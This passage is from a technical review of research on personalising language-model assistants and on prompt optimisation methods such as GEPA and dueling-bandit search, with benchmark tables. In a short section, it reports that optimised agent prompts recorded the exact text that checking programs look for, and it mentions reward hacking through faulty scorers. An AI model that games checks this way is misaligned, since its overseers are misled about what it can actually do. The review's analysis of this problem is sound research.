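P is the probability that the second model gives a response with the summary in its prompt, and P₀ is the probability without it. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant. A summary therefore gets a higher reward if it makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning makes such summaries more frequent. A penalty for moving too far from the original model's wording keeps them readable, and in practice it also made them shorter.

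Chen and colleagues used a small, three-billion-parameter Llama model and about 20,000 training examples per task. GPT-4o judged the responses using a user profile that the assistant never saw. The table gives each method's win rate against the same model with no information about the user, and the number of tokens the method added to the prompt.

| Task | Raw evidence in the prompt | Untrained summary | POPI summary |
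|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations for five levels of education | 49% (3,175 tokens) | 47% (536) | 64% (53) |
| Reviews of films and other media | 53% (3,049) | 58% (535) | 81% (321) |
| Role-play conversations | 35% (3,021) | 39% (529) | 55% (200) |

A summariser trained this way might learn phrases that help only the model it trained with. To check, the researchers gave the summaries to eight other models without further training. The average win rates were 71% for explanations, 80% for reviews and 53% for role-play. In role-play, three of the eight models did worse with the summary than with nothing, including Claude Sonnet 4, whose win rate was 38%. For explanations, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did better with the raw evidence than with POPI's summary, so a capable model can sometimes benefit from details that a short summary leaves out.

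### Rewriting the request

*Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PPOpt, a model that rewrites a user's request before the assistant sees it. PPOpt writes a profile of the user from her past conversations and new request, then uses the profile to rewrite the request. For example, it might change "Summarise this report" to "Summarise this report in about five lines, with the main findings first".

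The training data consist of more than 10,000 simulated conversations with about 2,000 invented users. One language model played the user and another the assistant, while a third added typing errors, vague wording and contradictions. PPOpt first learned to imitate profiles and rewritten requests from GPT-5.2. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for profiles that matched the invented user and for rewritten requests that led to better answers than the originals. When the researchers left out the reward for accurate profiles, the results became inconsistent, and some versions performed worse than after imitation alone.

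A language model rated how well the answers suited the user. The average rose from 5.41 with the original requests to 7.20 with PPOpt, while the rating for task completion fell from 8.48 to 8.26. Adding past conversations to the prompt raised the rating for suiting the user less, to 6.94, and lowered the rating for task completion more, to 7.89. On a test set of real conversations, the rating for suiting the user rose from 5.49 to between 7.10 and 7.35, depending on which model rewrote the requests, and task completion barely changed.

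These averages don't show what happens when a user's profile is wrong. The assistant then answers a request she never made, and she may not know why. In the simulated data, a request also counts as successful if the conversation ends without a follow-up, although a real user may have given up.

### Weak rewards

After a few months, an assistant may have stored more preferences than it can usefully put into one prompt. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, propose VARS, a system that learns online which ones to include. It stores each preference as a card with a condition and an action, such as "when solving algebra, show each step". It also keeps two vectors of 256 numbers for each user. One persists across sessions, and the other resets to zero at the start of each one. VARS ranks the cards by relevance to a new request and uses these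 vectors to add a bonus to some cards' scores.

The vectors change in response to weak rewards, which VARS calculates from keywords in the user's next message. Words such as "redo" and "incorrect" give a reward of −1, and words such as "thanks" and "continue" give up to +1. If she has changed the subject, the reward counts for less. The update to each vector z is

z ← z + η g (r − b)(v − μ)

Here r is the reward and b is the user's recent average reward. The vector v is the average of the cards VARS used, and μ is the average expected under its current ranking. The factor g, between 0 and 1, is a rough estimate of how much the choice of cards affected the reward, and η sets the step size. When the user reacts better than usual, z moves towards the cards VARS just used, and when the user reacts worse, it moves away from them. The session vector also fades gradually, so recent messages count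 for more.

Hao and colleagues tested VARS on a benchmark of long-term collaboration with 60 simulated users. The users had 43 preferences on average, and each completed 60 sessions of mathematics or programming.

| Method | Tasks completed | Sessions that ran out of turns | Tokens the user wrote per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |
| Written reflection after each session | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
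| Cards without user vectors | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 |
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |

VARS and written reflections did not differ significantly in the number of tasks completed. VARS did significantly reduce how much the user had to write and how many sessions ran out of turns, so its main benefit is that she has to repeat herself less.

It is less clear that the vectors learned her preferences. After 60 sessions, the average length of the lasting vectors was only 0.0033, so unless VARS gives them a very large weight, their bonus can only change the order of cards that are almost tied. Users with similar preferences had only slightly more similar vectors, with a correlation of 0.04. In a smaller test with a stronger assistant model, removing both vectors raised the share of sessions that ran out of turns from 10.7% to 14.0%, a much smaller effect than in the main test.

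### Text or activations

UPSHIFT adjusts a model's internal activations instead of putting the preference into words. Wang and colleagues argue that a user may repeatedly ask for missing steps or remove unwanted formatting without stating a rule, and that a written summary may capture only part of what she wants. The table compares their approach with written descriptions.

| | Written description | Steering vector (UPSHIFT) |
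|---|---|---|
| Data from each user | One edit for CIPHER, five texts in PROSE's test, four to eight choices in POPI's main tests | 60 conversations of four rounds in the main test |
| Cost | Extra model calls to write it, and extra tokens in each prompt | No training and no extra tokens in the prompt |
| Access | Any model that accepts a prompt | Only models whose activations the developer can read and change |
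| Moving to a new model | Possible, with mixed results | The developer has to calculate the vector again |
| Different contexts | Can hold conditions and exceptions | One vector for everything |
| Reading and correcting | The user can read it and rewrite it | The user can't read it, though an interface could let her adjust its strength |

The UPSHIFT experiments also raise doubts about how personal the vectors are. On the smaller model, steering gained up to 241 Elo points, but a user's own vector beat other users' vectors by only about 32 to 72 points. A 72-point lead means winning roughly 60% of comparisons. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from something the vectors have in common, perhaps a general shift towards the kind of answer people get after asking for a revision. This comparison covered only five users.

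Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested steering vectors on the preferences in PLUME. Some traits responded to steering much better than others, and the effect could weaken when the researchers applied a vector to a new writing task. The effect also dropped significantly as they combined more vectors, a serious limitation for a user who wants her emails informal, short and without a closing. On current evidence, a written description is the better choice for most assistants, mainly because the user can correct it.

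### Edits that are not preferences

A method that learns from edits has to assume that they express lasting preferences. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined data from 30,000 medical encounters in which an AI product had drafted the notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support. For example, a clinician might add a recent test result that the model had never seen. This edit supplies missing information and isn't evidence of how she likes notes to be written.

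To measure the effect on training, Jeong and colleagues simulated clinicians' edits to hospital summaries and fine-tuned models on them. Models trained on all the edits added more unsupported content to their summaries. When the researchers removed edits that were unsupported or reflected personal style, the models kept much of the improvement and largely stayed faithful to their input. An assistant for a single user needs a different filter, because it should learn that user's personal style. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) develops the theory of fine-tuning on edits.

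*DoubleAgents* (2025) comes closer to this with a prompt that tells a language model to decide first whether an edit to an email concerns format or style, and to learn nothing if it doesn't. The model should learn from a change of "Best regards" to "Thanks" but not from a change of date. CIPHER's prompt lacks this option and asks for a style preference after every substantial edit, so the model is likely to produce one even if the user only corrected the facts.

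The assistant also has to recognise when a preference applies. In the summary test, an assistant that used one description of the user's preferences for every summary caused 35% more editing than one that had learned nothing. POPI assumes that preferences don't depend on the request, and PLUME tells the assistant when they apply, so neither result shows how well an assistant would distinguish an email to a friend from one to a manager.

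Finally, the description has to capture the reason for the edit. The user who reads her summaries on the way into a meeting wants her morning reports summarised briefly, but she wants more detail on a contract she plans to study at her desk. A system that recorded only "prefers short summaries" would make the contract summary too short.

An unedited draft is even weaker evidence of a reason, yet CIPHER stores the description used to write it as though the user had confirmed it. For the user who accepted 60 of 100 long drafts because editing was tiresome, CIPHER would have stored the wrong description 60 times. When CIPHER merges five stored descriptions, it prompts for the most common preferences, so three drafts she tolerated can outweigh two she corrected. She could delete the wrong description, but only if the assistant shows her the list and she realises which entry is causing the long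 drafts.

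## Searching for better prompts by evolution and reflection

CIPHER stores a preference description as soon as a language model has written it, without checking whether it leads to better drafts. Prompt optimisation adds that check by running the assistant with each candidate prompt and comparing the scores.

Let x be a task, such as a report to summarise, and let m be whatever the scorer needs in order to judge the result, such as the length the user wants. With prompt π the assistant produces an output f(x; π), and the scorer gives it a number μ from 0 to 1. The search looks for the prompt with the highest expected score:

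maximise over π: E[ μ( f(x; π), m ) ]

The expectation E is over the tasks the assistant will receive. The search can change only the text of π. A *rollout* is one scored run of the assistant on one task, and the search can use at most B rollouts.

Early methods differ mainly in how they produce new candidate prompts. Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), from 2022, has a language model propose instructions that fit a set of example inputs and outputs, then keeps those that score highest. OPRO, EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder followed in September 2023. OPRO gives the model earlier prompts with their scores and has it write a better one. EvoPrompt maintains a population of prompts, has the model combine two of them (crossover) or alter one (mutation), and uses scores to select which to keep. Promptbreeder also selects by score, but it evolves the instructions for making mutations as well as the prompts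 themselves. In all four methods, the model that writes new prompts gets little information about why the old ones failed.

In *GEPA* (short for Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a reflection model reads what the assistant did, along with comments on what was wrong, and then revises the prompt.

### GEPA step by step

Suppose the starting prompt is "Summarise the report".

1. GEPA splits the examples into a feedback set, which the reflection model may read, and a validation set, which only supplies scores. It scores the starting prompt on every validation example.
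2. It chooses a parent from the pool of prompts found so far. At first the pool contains only the starting prompt.
3. Many systems chain several model calls, or *modules*, each with its own prompt. GEPA revises one module at a time, in rotation. A simple writing assistant has only one.
4. It runs the parent on a *minibatch* of three examples from the feedback set and records everything the model writes, including its reasoning and any use of tools.
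5. The scorer returns a number and a comment for each example, such as "0.2: 38 lines instead of about five, and no mention of the budget warning".
6. The reflection model reads the current prompt, the records, the scores and the comments, and writes a new prompt.
7. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three examples and discards it unless the average score rises.
8. A prompt that passes this test goes through full validation, which means a score on every validation example. It then joins the pool.
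9. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

An optional merging step takes two prompts from the pool that share an ancestor but differ from it in different modules, and combines the changed modules from each. Merging can't help an assistant with a single prompt. In the two maths benchmarks, where the system had only one module, scores were identical with and without it.

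*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) traces a complete search on competition maths problems. The one-line starting prompt scored 0.859 on the validation set. The first revision added two rules, to output only the final answer in a box and to prefer exact values to decimals, and scored 0.868. A revision of that prompt explained how to write multiple-choice answers and scored 0.919. Two other proposals failed the minibatch test. The final proposal passed and scored 0.912, so it stayed in the pool as a possible parent, but the 0.919 prompt remained the best.

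The minibatch test uses few rollouts but is unreliable. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026), in *AdaGEPA*, examined 458 revisions that passed it in searches on maths and instruction-following tasks. Only 233, or 51%, beat their parent on full validation, and 171 did worse. Full validation is therefore necessary, but it uses most of the budget. With 300 validation examples, testing a revision takes 6 rollouts if it fails the minibatch test and 306 if it passes, so a budget of 6,900 rollouts allows about 21 full validations.

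*Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) reduces full validation by first building a pool of 100 prompts using only minibatch tests, then fully validating just 20 of them. Two versions of the method, which differed in how they chose the 20, were tested on ten model-dataset combinations. At least one of them ranked first in seven of the ten, even though GEPA had 30 full validations. Choosing the 20 at random worked about as well as choosing them with a trained predictor.

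### Choosing which prompt to revise

Suppose the pool contains three prompts, and the validation set has one example of each of four kinds of writing.

| Prompt | Morning report | Contract | Email to a friend | Email to a manager | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A greedy search always revises C because it has the best average score. GEPA instead finds the highest-scoring prompt for each example, which is A for the report, B for the contract, and C for both emails. GEPA then removes any prompt that another one *dominates*, meaning the other scores at least as well on every example and better on at least one. For instance, a prompt with scores of (0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5) would tie with A on the report but be removed because A dominates it. The remaining prompts form the *Pareto front*.

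GEPA picks the parent at random from this front, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which each prompt leads. Here the probabilities are 1/4 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/2 for C. Half of all revisions therefore start from A or B, which have lower averages than C but may contain good rules that C lacks. For example, B may have a rule for contracts that a revision could keep while fixing the rest of the prompt.

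Agrawal and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which prompt to revise, using four benchmarks. Pareto selection raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the best four.

However, GEPA keeps this diversity only during the search. It still returns the prompt with the best average, C, so the user gets contract summaries that score 0.6, although the search found a prompt that scores 0.9 on contracts. Using A for reports, B for contracts and C for emails would raise the average from 0.6 to 0.75.

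Prompts that suit a rare context do worst under this rule. If one task in 20 is a contract, raising the contract score from 0.4 to 0.9 adds only 0.025 to the average. A prompt that leaves contracts at 0.4 and gains 0.03 on all other tasks adds 0.0285, so it is chosen instead. A single prompt can include a separate instruction for contracts, and the reflection model may write one, but the final choice still weights contracts only by their share of the validation set. CIPHER avoids this problem by keeping a separate description for each context, as long as it retrieves the right one.

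### GEPA against reinforcement learning and an earlier optimiser

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with two established methods. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. MIPROv2 keeps the weights fixed and searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples for the prompt. These are the test scores with Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

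| Benchmark | What earns the score | Start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correct answers that draw on several articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench | Output that meets precise constraints | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| HoVer | Finding all the documents needed to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | Good answers that don't leak private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
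| AIME 2025 | Correct answers to competition maths | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | Correct answers to maths problems | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each benchmark. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051, about as many as MIPROv2. GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six benchmarks, all but AIME, though by less than three points on two of the five.

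With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2, and MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7. There was no GRPO comparison for this model. Merging raised GEPA's average to 66.4 with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it with Qwen, where the IFBench score fell to 28.2, well below the starting prompt's score. The prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, so a prompt can keep much of its benefit when a developer changes the model.

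GRPO received only a number for each answer, while GEPA received written comments, which on HotpotQA and HoVer listed the documents the system still had to find. Part of GEPA's lead may therefore come from better feedback rather than a better search. Feedback can't explain all of it, because TextGrad and Trace, two other optimisers that work with written comments, had the same scorer and nearly the same comments on GPT-4.1 Mini but gained only 6.1 and 3.3 points.

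### What the reflection model should read

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested the value of comments directly in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They used GEPA to improve an assistant that searches documents and writes reports with citations. The usual comments reported separately whether each link worked, whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. With these comments, the score on new topics rose by 0.075. With a single overall number instead, it fell by 0.021. Each figure is the average of only two prompt searches, but the difference is plausible because a score of "0.6" alone doesn't show which of the three to fix.

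*What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared nine strategies for choosing which examples to show the reflection model, using five datasets and a search similar to GEPA. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, both performed the tasks and revised the prompts. The table covers five of the strategies.

| What the reflection model read | Average gain on test questions |
|---|---|
| Failures only | +8.0 points |
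| A balanced mix of failures and successes | +7.5 |
| No examples, but with a minibatch test of each revision | +4.5 |
| Examples at random | +3.6 |
| No examples and no minibatch test | +1.4 |

The failures-only strategy leads mostly because of one dataset, LiveBench-Math, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. Its average gain on the other four datasets was 1.5 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, every strategy that changed the prompt made the results worse.

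Revisions written without any examples did slightly better than revisions based on random examples, as long as a minibatch test followed. In this experiment, testing the revisions seems to have mattered at least as much as the examples given to the model. A stronger reflection model might make better use of the examples. The smaller differences may also be noise, because Zhou and Cheng ran each search only once, and the score of an unchanged prompt varied by up to 1.3 points between evaluations.

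The failures-only result is mildly encouraging for an assistant that learns from corrections, since a correction records a failure. But the assistant would still need other examples to check that fixing one summary hasn't made others worse.

Before each reflection, AdaGEPA may replace one of the three examples in the minibatch with one that targets something the parent does badly. Chen and colleagues compared it with standard GEPA on six benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 Mini for the tasks and GPT-5.1 for reflection. At the end of the main experiment, AdaGEPA's average validation score was higher on all six, by 0.7 to 3.0 points.

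AdaGEPA's most striking result was on a dialogue task in which the system has to record everything a customer has asked for. On new conversations about familiar services, the system got the complete record right 7.7 percentage points more often with AdaGEPA's prompts than with GEPA's, after half as many rollouts. In two further studies of the same task, AdaGEPA again led halfway through, but its lead on the main validation measure had disappeared by the end. Its main advantage on this task therefore seems to be speed, which would matter if each rollout took up a user's time.

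In a control experiment, replacing the third example with a random one gave no improvement over GEPA. Replacing all three examples with ones chosen for difficulty and coverage helped early in the search but not later. It seems the replacement has to fit the weakness, and the reflection model also needs some ordinary examples.

### Gains that disappear on new questions

Giummarra and colleagues tested GEPA on two larger open models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, running on local computers. They also tested SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice that the model reads before each task. SkillOpt makes up to four edits at a time and keeps them only if they improve the score on a separate set of examples. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the revisions for both methods.

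| Test questions | Model | One-line prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt | Prompt written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek | 85.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 86.8 |

On HotpotQA, no other prompt beat the one-line prompt, and GEPA's search with Qwen returned the original. By contrast, Agrawal and colleagues reported a 20-point gain on a version of HotpotQA in which the system also had to search for the articles. Giummarra and colleagues gave the models the relevant paragraphs, and both models already answered briefly and accurately without detailed instructions.

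GEPA helped on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. With DeepSeek, much of the gain came because the new prompt made the model give its answer in the form that the scoring program expected, so some near misses became correct. For a user who wants five lines and no pleasantries, the form of the answer is also a large part of what the assistant has to learn.

SkillOpt's results show how misleading a validation score can be. With Qwen on HotpotQA, the edit it accepted raised the score on the selection examples by 15.6 points and lowered the test score by 3.2. Such reversals can happen because the search compares many prompts on the same few examples and keeps the winner, which may simply have been lucky. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the effect of luck as

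apparent gain ≈ (σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where n is the number of validation examples, k is the number of prompts compared, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference in score between the new prompt and the original from one example to the next. This is the improvement that the winner would appear to offer if none of the prompts were really better.

On MATH-500 with DeepSeek, SkillOpt compared 20 prompts (k) on 50 examples (n), with σ at 0.24, so luck would account for 8.3 points. Its apparent gain was 6.0 points, but its gain on the test questions was only 0.4. GEPA compared three prompts on 100 examples, so luck would account for about 3.4 points. Its apparent gain was also 6.0 points, and its gain on the test questions was 4.4. The formula somewhat overstates the effect of luck, and the researchers treat it only as a rough guide.

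A single user's data would make the problem worse. If an assistant compares ten prompts on 20 of the user's past summaries and σ is 0.3, the winner could appear about 14 points better by luck alone.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports a smaller loss. Across 17 prompts that an optimiser had edited, the average gain was 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 on the test examples.

### Prompts that absorb their training tasks

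A reflection model can raise the score by finding a general rule or by writing down details of the examples it has seen. GEPA's original instructions encourage both by telling the model to look for strategies that generalise and to include all the "niche and domain specific factual information" it can find, in case the assistant doesn't have it later.

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) followed the effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands. They first gave GEPA 200 rollouts to improve a GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard tasks. They then added 10 new tasks, tested the agent on all 22, and gave GEPA another 200 rollouts. They ran each task twice in every test.

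The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first phase and 195 after the second. Much of the new text was lessons about individual tasks. One lesson named a web server setup task and gave the exact location required for the file hello.html. Others recorded the exact text the checking program would look for.

On the 12 original tasks, the agent's successes rose from 15 to 17 out of 24 attempts. On the ten new tasks, they fell from 10 to 7 out of 20. Over all 22 tasks, the optimised agent succeeded in 24 of 44 attempts, one fewer than the original agent. After the second phase, the optimised agent succeeded in 32 of 44 attempts, but by then GEPA had trained on all the tasks, so this figure doesn't measure how well the longer prompt would do on new ones.

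There were so few attempts that luck could have changed the ranking. The best results came from RELAI-VCL, a method from the researchers' own company, which succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts on the new tasks. It can change the agent's code as well as its prompt, and it rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. The comparison doesn't establish how much that rule contributed. Still, the task names and file paths in GEPA's prompt are direct evidence that GEPA had written details of its training tasks into the prompt.

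Lumer and colleagues found even more memorisation but less harm. Nearly half of the winning prompt for their research assistant was training questions with their answers. The prompt still raised the score on 500 questions about new topics from 0.702 to 0.781, because the rest contained useful rules, such as giving each claim its own citation and checking that the cited page supports it.

The memorised answers seem to have added nothing. The score rose by 0.090 on the questions whose answers were in the prompt, about as much as on new topics. The researchers also removed the memorised material by hand and kept only the rules. On 100 new questions, this shorter prompt scored 0.731, the original prompt 0.684 and the full optimised prompt 0.767. The full prompt's lead over the shorter one was not statistically significant.

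Copying is less common in some other searches. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* checked 19 prompts for eight-word sequences from the benchmark and found none in 16 of them, though this check would miss paraphrases.

Prompts also grow without copying anything. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026), prompts on two of three tasks kept getting longer after the score had stopped rising. Limiting the length does not fully solve the problem. *ESPO* (2026) reports that a cap on GEPA's prompts made them 38% shorter. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points on one dataset and fell by 0.2 on another, and on both it remained well below that of ESPO, a rival method that groups errors by type before revising the prompt. *TextReg* (2026) compared two methods that produce compact prompts and found that one did consistently better on tasks unlike the training tasks, so the content of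 a short prompt matters too.

Memorising too much is harder to define for a personal assistant. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) warns its optimiser, in the instructions, that the same task will never come up again. That suits a benchmark, but the summary user gets a similar report every morning. The lines "put the budget warnings first" and "mention the hiring freeze" both came from particular reports, but the first will be useful tomorrow, while the second may be out of date by next week. Both would score well on a validation set of last month's reports, whereas a set of later reports would show whether the second was out of date.

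### The scores behind these results

Most of these experiments use scores that a program can check against a known answer, such as whether a maths answer matches the solution, a document is on the list, or a terminal task passes its tests. PUPA is a partial exception, because half of its score is for the quality of the response. Lumer and colleagues relied largely on language models as judges. One of the researchers labelled a sample of citations without seeing the judges' decisions and agreed with them about 80% of the time.

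None of the scores measures what a particular user wants. The results are good evidence that GEPA can find instructions that raise a clear and repeatable score, especially when the starting prompt leaves room for improvement, but much weaker evidence that it can learn a preference. A contract summary has no answer key, so its score would have to come from the user's judgement or a substitute for it, and continued searching may also find prompts that exploit faults in the substitute.

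The number of scores these methods need is another obstacle. GEPA's budget for HotpotQA was 6,871 rollouts, which a user judging one summary a morning would need almost 19 years to score. Even the 240 rollouts in the main search by Lumer and colleagues would take her eight months, and she would have to read several versions of the same old reports.

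## Using a person's judgements to guide prompt search

A user's judgements are noisy as well as few, and she can more easily say which of two drafts she prefers than score either one. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2024) argues that numerical scores from users are usually unreliable and introduces a search that needs only comparisons.

A single comparison gives little information. A knockout contest among 200 prompts takes 199 comparisons even if the user never makes a mistake. If she picks the better of two prompts only 60% of the time, she has to compare them about 65 times before her majority choice has a 95% chance of being right. A practical method therefore has to learn about many prompts from each choice, or get some of its evidence elsewhere.

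### Duels between prompts

Let u(x) be the value to the user of the responses that prompt x produces. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives the probability that she prefers a response from x₁ to one from x₂:

P(x₁ beats x₂) = σ(u(x₁) − u(x₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β absorbed into u. If x₁ is better by 1 point, it wins 73% of the time, and if it is better by 3 points, it wins 95% of the time. The randomness comes from variation in the summaries as well as her mistakes, because the same prompt can produce a good summary one day and a poor one the next.

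Deciding which prompts to compare is a *dueling bandit* problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after the slot machine, a learner repeatedly picks one option, sees its reward, and has to balance trying new options against using the best one so far. In the dueling version, the learner picks two options and finds out only which one won. Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, give two ways to measure the regret of a round, where u* is the value of the best option:

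average regret = u* − (u₁ + u₂)/2

weak regret = u* − max(u₁, u₂)

Weak regret suits a user who takes the better draft and ignores the other. Average regret is fairer if she has to read both.

### Picking the next two prompts

The method of Lin and colleagues works as follows.

1. The user supplies a rough prompt or a few examples, and a language model writes 200 candidate prompts.
2. A second model turns each candidate into a vector, and a small neural network estimates the candidate's value h(x) from that vector.
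3. After each choice, the method retrains the network on all the choices so far. Training minimises −Σ log σ(h(winner) − h(loser)) + λ‖w‖², where w stands for the network's weights and λ keeps them small.
4. The first prompt in the next duel is the one with the highest h(x). The second is the one with the highest h(x) + ν d(x). The bonus d(x) is large if x differs from the first prompt in ways that earlier duels haven't tested.
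5. The user sees one response from each prompt and picks one.

At the end, the method returns the prompt with the highest estimate among those it has tried.

One update is easy to follow by hand with four prompts instead of 200, and with a weighted sum of two features, shortness and bullet points, instead of a network. Suppose the user compares a full page with five lines, both without bullet points, and picks the five lines. With λ = 0.1, as in the experiments, training gives shortness a weight of 1.18 and leaves bullet points at 0. The two short prompts now tie for first place, so suppose the method takes the plain one. The duel tested a difference in length, so another difference in length adds only 1/1.1 to the square of the bonus, while an untested difference in bullet points adds 1/0.1. With ν = 1, the totals are:

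| Prompt | Estimate h | Bonus d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full page | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Five lines (first prompt) | 1.18 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Full page, bullet points | 0 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Five lines, bullet points | 1.18 | 3.16 | 4.34 |

The next duel is therefore between five plain lines and five lines with bullet points. Her first choice raised the estimates of both short prompts, although she had seen only one of them. The next choice will show whether she prefers bullet points, which she hasn't judged yet.

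If she picks the plain version again, bullet points get a weight of −1.18. The plain five-line prompt then has a higher total than any rival, so the rule pairs it with itself. The search effectively ends after two choices, either of which might have been careless. With ν = 2, the rule would keep testing rivals. In the experiments, setting ν to 0 made the results worse, but raising it to 10 did little harm.

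Lin and colleagues tested the method for 150 rounds on 30 simple tasks, and on average it beat random search and two other bandit methods. Accuracy improved faster on some tasks than others. The best instruction for naming opposites went from 45% to 70% accuracy after 10 choices. On a task that required judging the sentiment of a text, accuracy was still zero after 60 choices and reached 90% after 120. At one choice a morning, 120 choices would take four months.

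A program, not a person, made all of these choices, despite the paper's title. It picked winners with the Bradley–Terry formula, using each prompt's accuracy as its value and rescaling the values to a standard deviation of 10. At that scale, the program picks the better of two random prompts roughly 96% of the time. When the researchers added noise, the method's lead shrank, and at the highest noise levels all the methods did about equally well.

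Verma and colleagues prove that regret per round shrinks towards zero under a very similar rule, but the proof requires an extremely wide network. The network in the prompt experiments had two layers of 32 units.

### Borrowing from earlier users

An assistant would learn more from a new user's first few choices if it already knew how people's tastes tend to vary. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) tested this idea in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, using a tutor with six fixed prompts, each for a different teaching style, such as rigorous proofs, worked examples, guiding questions or a concise cheat sheet.

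Simulated students arrive one at a time, ask 24 questions each and never return. For every question, the tutor shows answers in two styles and the student picks one. The regret of a round is how far each answer falls short of the student's best option, added over the two answers. Even a tutor that knew the student perfectly would have to show a second-best answer, so the researchers subtract this unavoidable regret. They then take the regret that remains when the pairs are chosen at random, and report how much of it each method removes.

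Their method, CODuel, describes a student by seven weights. Six measure how much she likes each style, and the seventh measures how closely she follows another model's rating of which style suits the question. After each session, CODuel updates a distribution over the weights of all the students so far. It uses this distribution as the prior for a new student and updates its estimate of her weights after each choice she makes. CODuel may show her a worse pair of answers if her choice between them is likely to improve later answers.

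| Method | Eight new student profiles | 350 mixtures of traits | Mixtures with added quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same two styles for everyone | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| Learns each student from scratch | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| Starts from the average earlier student | 23% | 37% | 38% |
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Ideal weights for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Sharing a prior across students reduced the remaining regret by 23% to 26% compared with learning each student's preferences from scratch. The reduction grew from about 15% for the first quarter of students to between 27% and 31% for the last quarter. The earliest students gained nothing, because CODuel doesn't use the shared prior until at least eight sessions are complete.

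With the eight new profiles, starting from the average student was worse than starting from scratch, presumably because few students resembled the average. This is a milder form of the problem with pooled ratings in RLHF. CODuel avoids this problem by also learning how widely students differ, and by ignoring the shared prior when it hasn't helped to predict earlier students' choices. In a simulation where students had nothing in common, removing this safeguard raised the remaining regret to 13% above the level from learning from scratch.

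A language model played all the students. Two of the researchers also judged 204 pairs in the students' place. The model agreed with one of them 74% of the time and with the other 73%, and the two researchers agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. Real choices are therefore likely to be much noisier than those in the tests by Lin and colleagues. Puech and colleagues warn that the style students prefer may not be the one that teaches them most, which matters because a student who asks for help with a proof usually wants to understand it.

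### When each evaluation is expensive

*TextBO* (Kang and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) uses fewer evaluations by having a language model, called the *critic*, compare many versions of a prompt before the real scorer judges one.

1. The critic suggests five edits to the current prompt, and the system produces an output from each edited version.
2. The critic compares the outputs in a knockout contest, and the prompt behind the winner becomes the current one. TextBO repeats these two steps five times.
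3. The real scorer evaluates the final output. If the score hasn't risen, the search goes back to the earlier prompt.
4. The critic compares the best and worst outputs so far and writes a few general rules to guide later edits.

Each real evaluation therefore follows 25 trial outputs. Kang and Yoganarasimhan prove, under idealised assumptions, that picking the best of several edits in this way favours edits whose value the critic is unsure about. This selection method has a similar effect to the bonus d(x) but doesn't require calculating a bonus.

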